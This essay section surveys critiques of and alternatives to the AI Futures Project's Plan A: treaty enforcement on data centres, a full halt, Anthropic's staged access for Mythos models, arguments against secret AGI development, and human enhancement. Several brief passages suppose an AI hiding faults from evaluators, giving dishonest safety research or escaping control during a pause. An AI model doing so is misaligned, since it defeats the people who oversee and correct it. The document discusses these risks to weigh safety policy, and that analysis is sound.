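The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how two countries could destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle a disagreement. In a scene set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. The essay argues that countries would hesitate to put their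 economies at each other's mercy without a better way to settle disputes. A country that depended less on chips might trigger the destruction to weaken its rival.

Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present race, and that he would welcome a better one. The essay also expresses doubt that China would feel the need for an agreement, since it leads in many other industries and is only months behind in AI. Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken China's motive, but thought the United States would have more reason to want an agreement if China caught up.

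Inspectors with physical access to data centres might also be able to read what people ask their AI systems. Plan A sets aside some computing power for services that keep no record of their users' questions, but caps it at the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide. The cap for services without this protection is 100 billion, a million times as much. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not get around the monitoring by running one themselves.

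Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives to Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would know less about it. He added that the plan would still work fairly well with far more private use and without the ban on open weights. One reader replied that governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version that left them with all the power, and asked why China would choose the version with privacy. Kokotajlo answered that several governments sharing power, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why they would keep to the original plan.

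Many people reject the plan because they do not expect superintelligence soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who would oppose the plan if AI were an ordinary technology and lean towards it if superintelligence were coming by 2030. Buterin is unsure which is true, and suggests that both camps agree now on a list of warning events, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, because AI has already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

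### A full halt

Some critics think Plan A does not go far enough. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects people who use AI to help with safety work to settle on wrong answers. He would prefer the scenario's Plan S, which shuts down advanced AI development altogether. But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch.

A reader of the scenario suggested that governments make a halt hard to reverse by destroying many of the existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement later collapsed, developers might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, and governments could use that time to negotiate again. The AI Futures Project's Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main concern was that 100,000 hidden chips, which give a country little advantage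 when everyone has data centres, could give it a large one if nobody else did. The reader answered that chips may wear out after about five years, and that spies would probably discover a secret project.

The authors prefer Plan A partly because they doubt a halt would last. Treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 13% chance of lasting forty. A long halt is safest if it makes the world better prepared each year, or if destroying the factories makes a collapse less dangerous.

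### Staged access

Anthropic has tried a more modest approach that needs no treaty. In early April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Confirming, reporting and repairing the flaws now took more time than finding them.

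According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with existing partners and the US government. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released its next model in two versions a week later.

| Version | Who can use it | Safeguards |
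|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Passes some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic lifts some of them |

Staged access greatly reduces the number of people who hold a dangerous capability. If each of 200 organisations has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. With a million holders at the same odds, misuse by at least one is nearly certain. The real risk from the 200 organisations is higher, because each has many employees and someone could steal an employee's account.

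Defenders also get a short head start. Open-weight models have recently been six or seven months behind the leading models in hacking, so the advantage defenders gained in April would run out in October or November. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they repair it by then. An organisation that finds 100 serious flaws a week but can repair only 20 has 800 unrepaired ones after ten weeks, and a list of them that would be useful to a thief.

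Anthropic decides which organisations qualify for access, but governments have some control. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a later version that vetted organisations can apply to use, includes a notice that export controls on Mythos 5 had ended and that the company had restored access for a set of American organisations. A hospital in Kenya may need protection as much as one in Ohio, but Kenyans have no vote on American export controls, and neither hospital has a say in Anthropic's choices.

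Anthropic's interests also affect its safeguards. Giving weaker answers to distillation requests may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also makes the model harder for competitors to copy. An independent body could set the access rules instead, though it would need enough expertise to judge each new model quickly.

Like iterative deployment, staged access does not slow the company's work on its next model. It also does little to help outsiders build or modify AI. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, praised Plan A for approaching safety through more information sharing and wider distribution instead of limiting the best models to AI companies, governments and chosen partners.

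### The case against secret development

Kokotajlo argued in 2025, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, that the stage when only a company's own staff have a new model could be the most dangerous. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo estimated that the public usually learns of a new leading capability three to nine months after it exists. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build even stronger systems.

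In that case, a few dozen people would judge whether the system was safe. They might be under pressure to finish first, and they could easily miss a fault that the AI was trying to hide. If they controlled it, they would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo expected the company to tell the White House, because a president who was part of the secret would be less likely to shut the project down.

He once thought openness would make the race worse, much as Bostrom argued in 2017. He changed his mind because he came to believe that competitors would race almost as hard as they could anyway. Secrecy might also fail against the people it was meant to keep out, as when the American atomic bomb project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

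Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish the test scores of their best internal systems and their reasons for thinking those systems are safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. He did not want companies to publish the weights of their strongest models, but at least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model a company uses internally. He thought this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger.

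The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case for giving outside researchers access, because they might have noticed the behaviour of OpenAI's unreleased model earlier. But any of the 10,000 researchers could misuse their access, so the monitoring has to be effective.

One reader made a more basic objection, that power belongs to whoever decides the AI's goals. Telling the public would not change this by itself, and telling the government might only transfer the power from a company to a president. Publicity gives voters and courts a chance to object, but they still need some way to make the company or the president listen.

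### Enhancing humans first

If people cannot yet make superintelligence safe, they could first make themselves more capable. In the 1993 essay that predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, Vinge also discussed "intelligence amplification", mainly through closer links between people and computers. He thought this might be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But he feared that enhanced individuals would become a sinister elite. Because evolution has also left humans with violent instincts, a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

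In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky doubted that large improvements to the brain would come before AI, because the brain did not evolve to be modified by its owner. He compared the task to enlarging a bird to the size of a jumbo jet while keeping it able to fly, which he thought would be harder than building an aeroplane.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers the order in which technologies should arrive. Smarter people would probably build advanced AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. But they might improve even more at working out how to control it, because that problem depends more on foresight than on trial and error. Bostrom therefore thought cognitive enhancement would probably lower the risk from AI on balance.

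In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence and suggest that enhanced humans might find a way forward that present researchers cannot.

Kokotajlo explained to readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario why he had left human enhancement out of Plan S. He thought it was only one of several ways to prepare the world, along with better public debate and reliable lie detectors. He also thought enhanced people might still race towards superintelligence, and do it faster, since many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent and are building advanced AI. The reader who had asked replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop such a race, and that a much more intelligent world would have options nobody can see today.

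The reader imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. Choosing among ten embryos could plausibly add less than a sixth of that. Kokotajlo thought such a change was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. Most parents would probably wait until the first enhanced children had grown up, so even very fast progress would take about 40 years.

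A small group of enhanced researchers could be ready sooner. The table gives two illustrative schedules for a programme that starts in 2027.

| Stage | Fast schedule | Slower schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists develop a method and test its safety | 5 years | 15 years |
| The first children grow up and train as researchers | 25 years | 25 years |
| They work out how to make superintelligence safe | 5 years | 15 years |
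| Finished in | 2062 | 2082 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that fully automates AI research is the end of 2028. On that forecast, the fast schedule needs a pause of about 33 years, more than three times the delay in Plan A. A child born in 2030 would be ten when Plan A's superintelligence arrived. The pause would have an even chance of lasting 33 years only if the risk of collapse were no more than about 2% a year.

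Enhancing adults would avoid most of the wait. A reader in the same discussion co-wrote a proposal to raise adult intelligence by editing genes in the brain, but now calls it very overoptimistic without major breakthroughs in editing and in getting the edits into the brain. He thinks methods that work on embryos are quite likely to succeed within a couple of decades. The expert-level AI systems in Plan A might speed up research on either approach.

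The proposal also raises a problem of access. A few hundred enhanced researchers could be ready decades before the whole population could be enhanced, but everyone else would have to trust them with the most important decisions about AI. If governments waited until enhancement was widely available, the pause would have to last even longer.

### What each proposal assumes

| Proposal | Speed | Control | Enforcement | What happens if an assumption is false |
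|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Governments can agree before superintelligence arrives and finish before the agreement collapses | People can contain expert-level AI and get honest safety research from it | Inspectors can trace nearly all chips, and each side would destroy the other's data centres | Countries race with far more chips than before, or AI escapes during the pause |
| Slow software progress without new chips | Software can improve in small steps | Developers can make AI safe even if they can't read its reasoning | Governments can stop chip production and limit leaks | Better software reaches hidden projects, or developers miss a dangerous fault |
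| Full halt | Advanced AI will need large numbers of specialised chips for decades | Nobody can make superintelligence safe soon | Governments can keep the ban in place and find hidden projects | One hidden project gets ahead while everyone else has stopped |
| Staged access | Competitors need months to match the model, and defenders can repair flaws in that time | Safeguards on the public version work | The company and the government choose trustworthy users | Attackers get the capability before defenders are ready |
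| No secret development | Outsiders have time to study each model before the next | They can find faults that the developer missed | Companies report honestly, and someone can make them act on criticism | The public learns of the danger but can't stop it |
| Enhancing humans first | AI development can stop for at least three decades | Enhanced people use their abilities to make AI safe instead of racing | The pause survives many changes of government | Superintelligence arrives while the first enhanced children are still at school |
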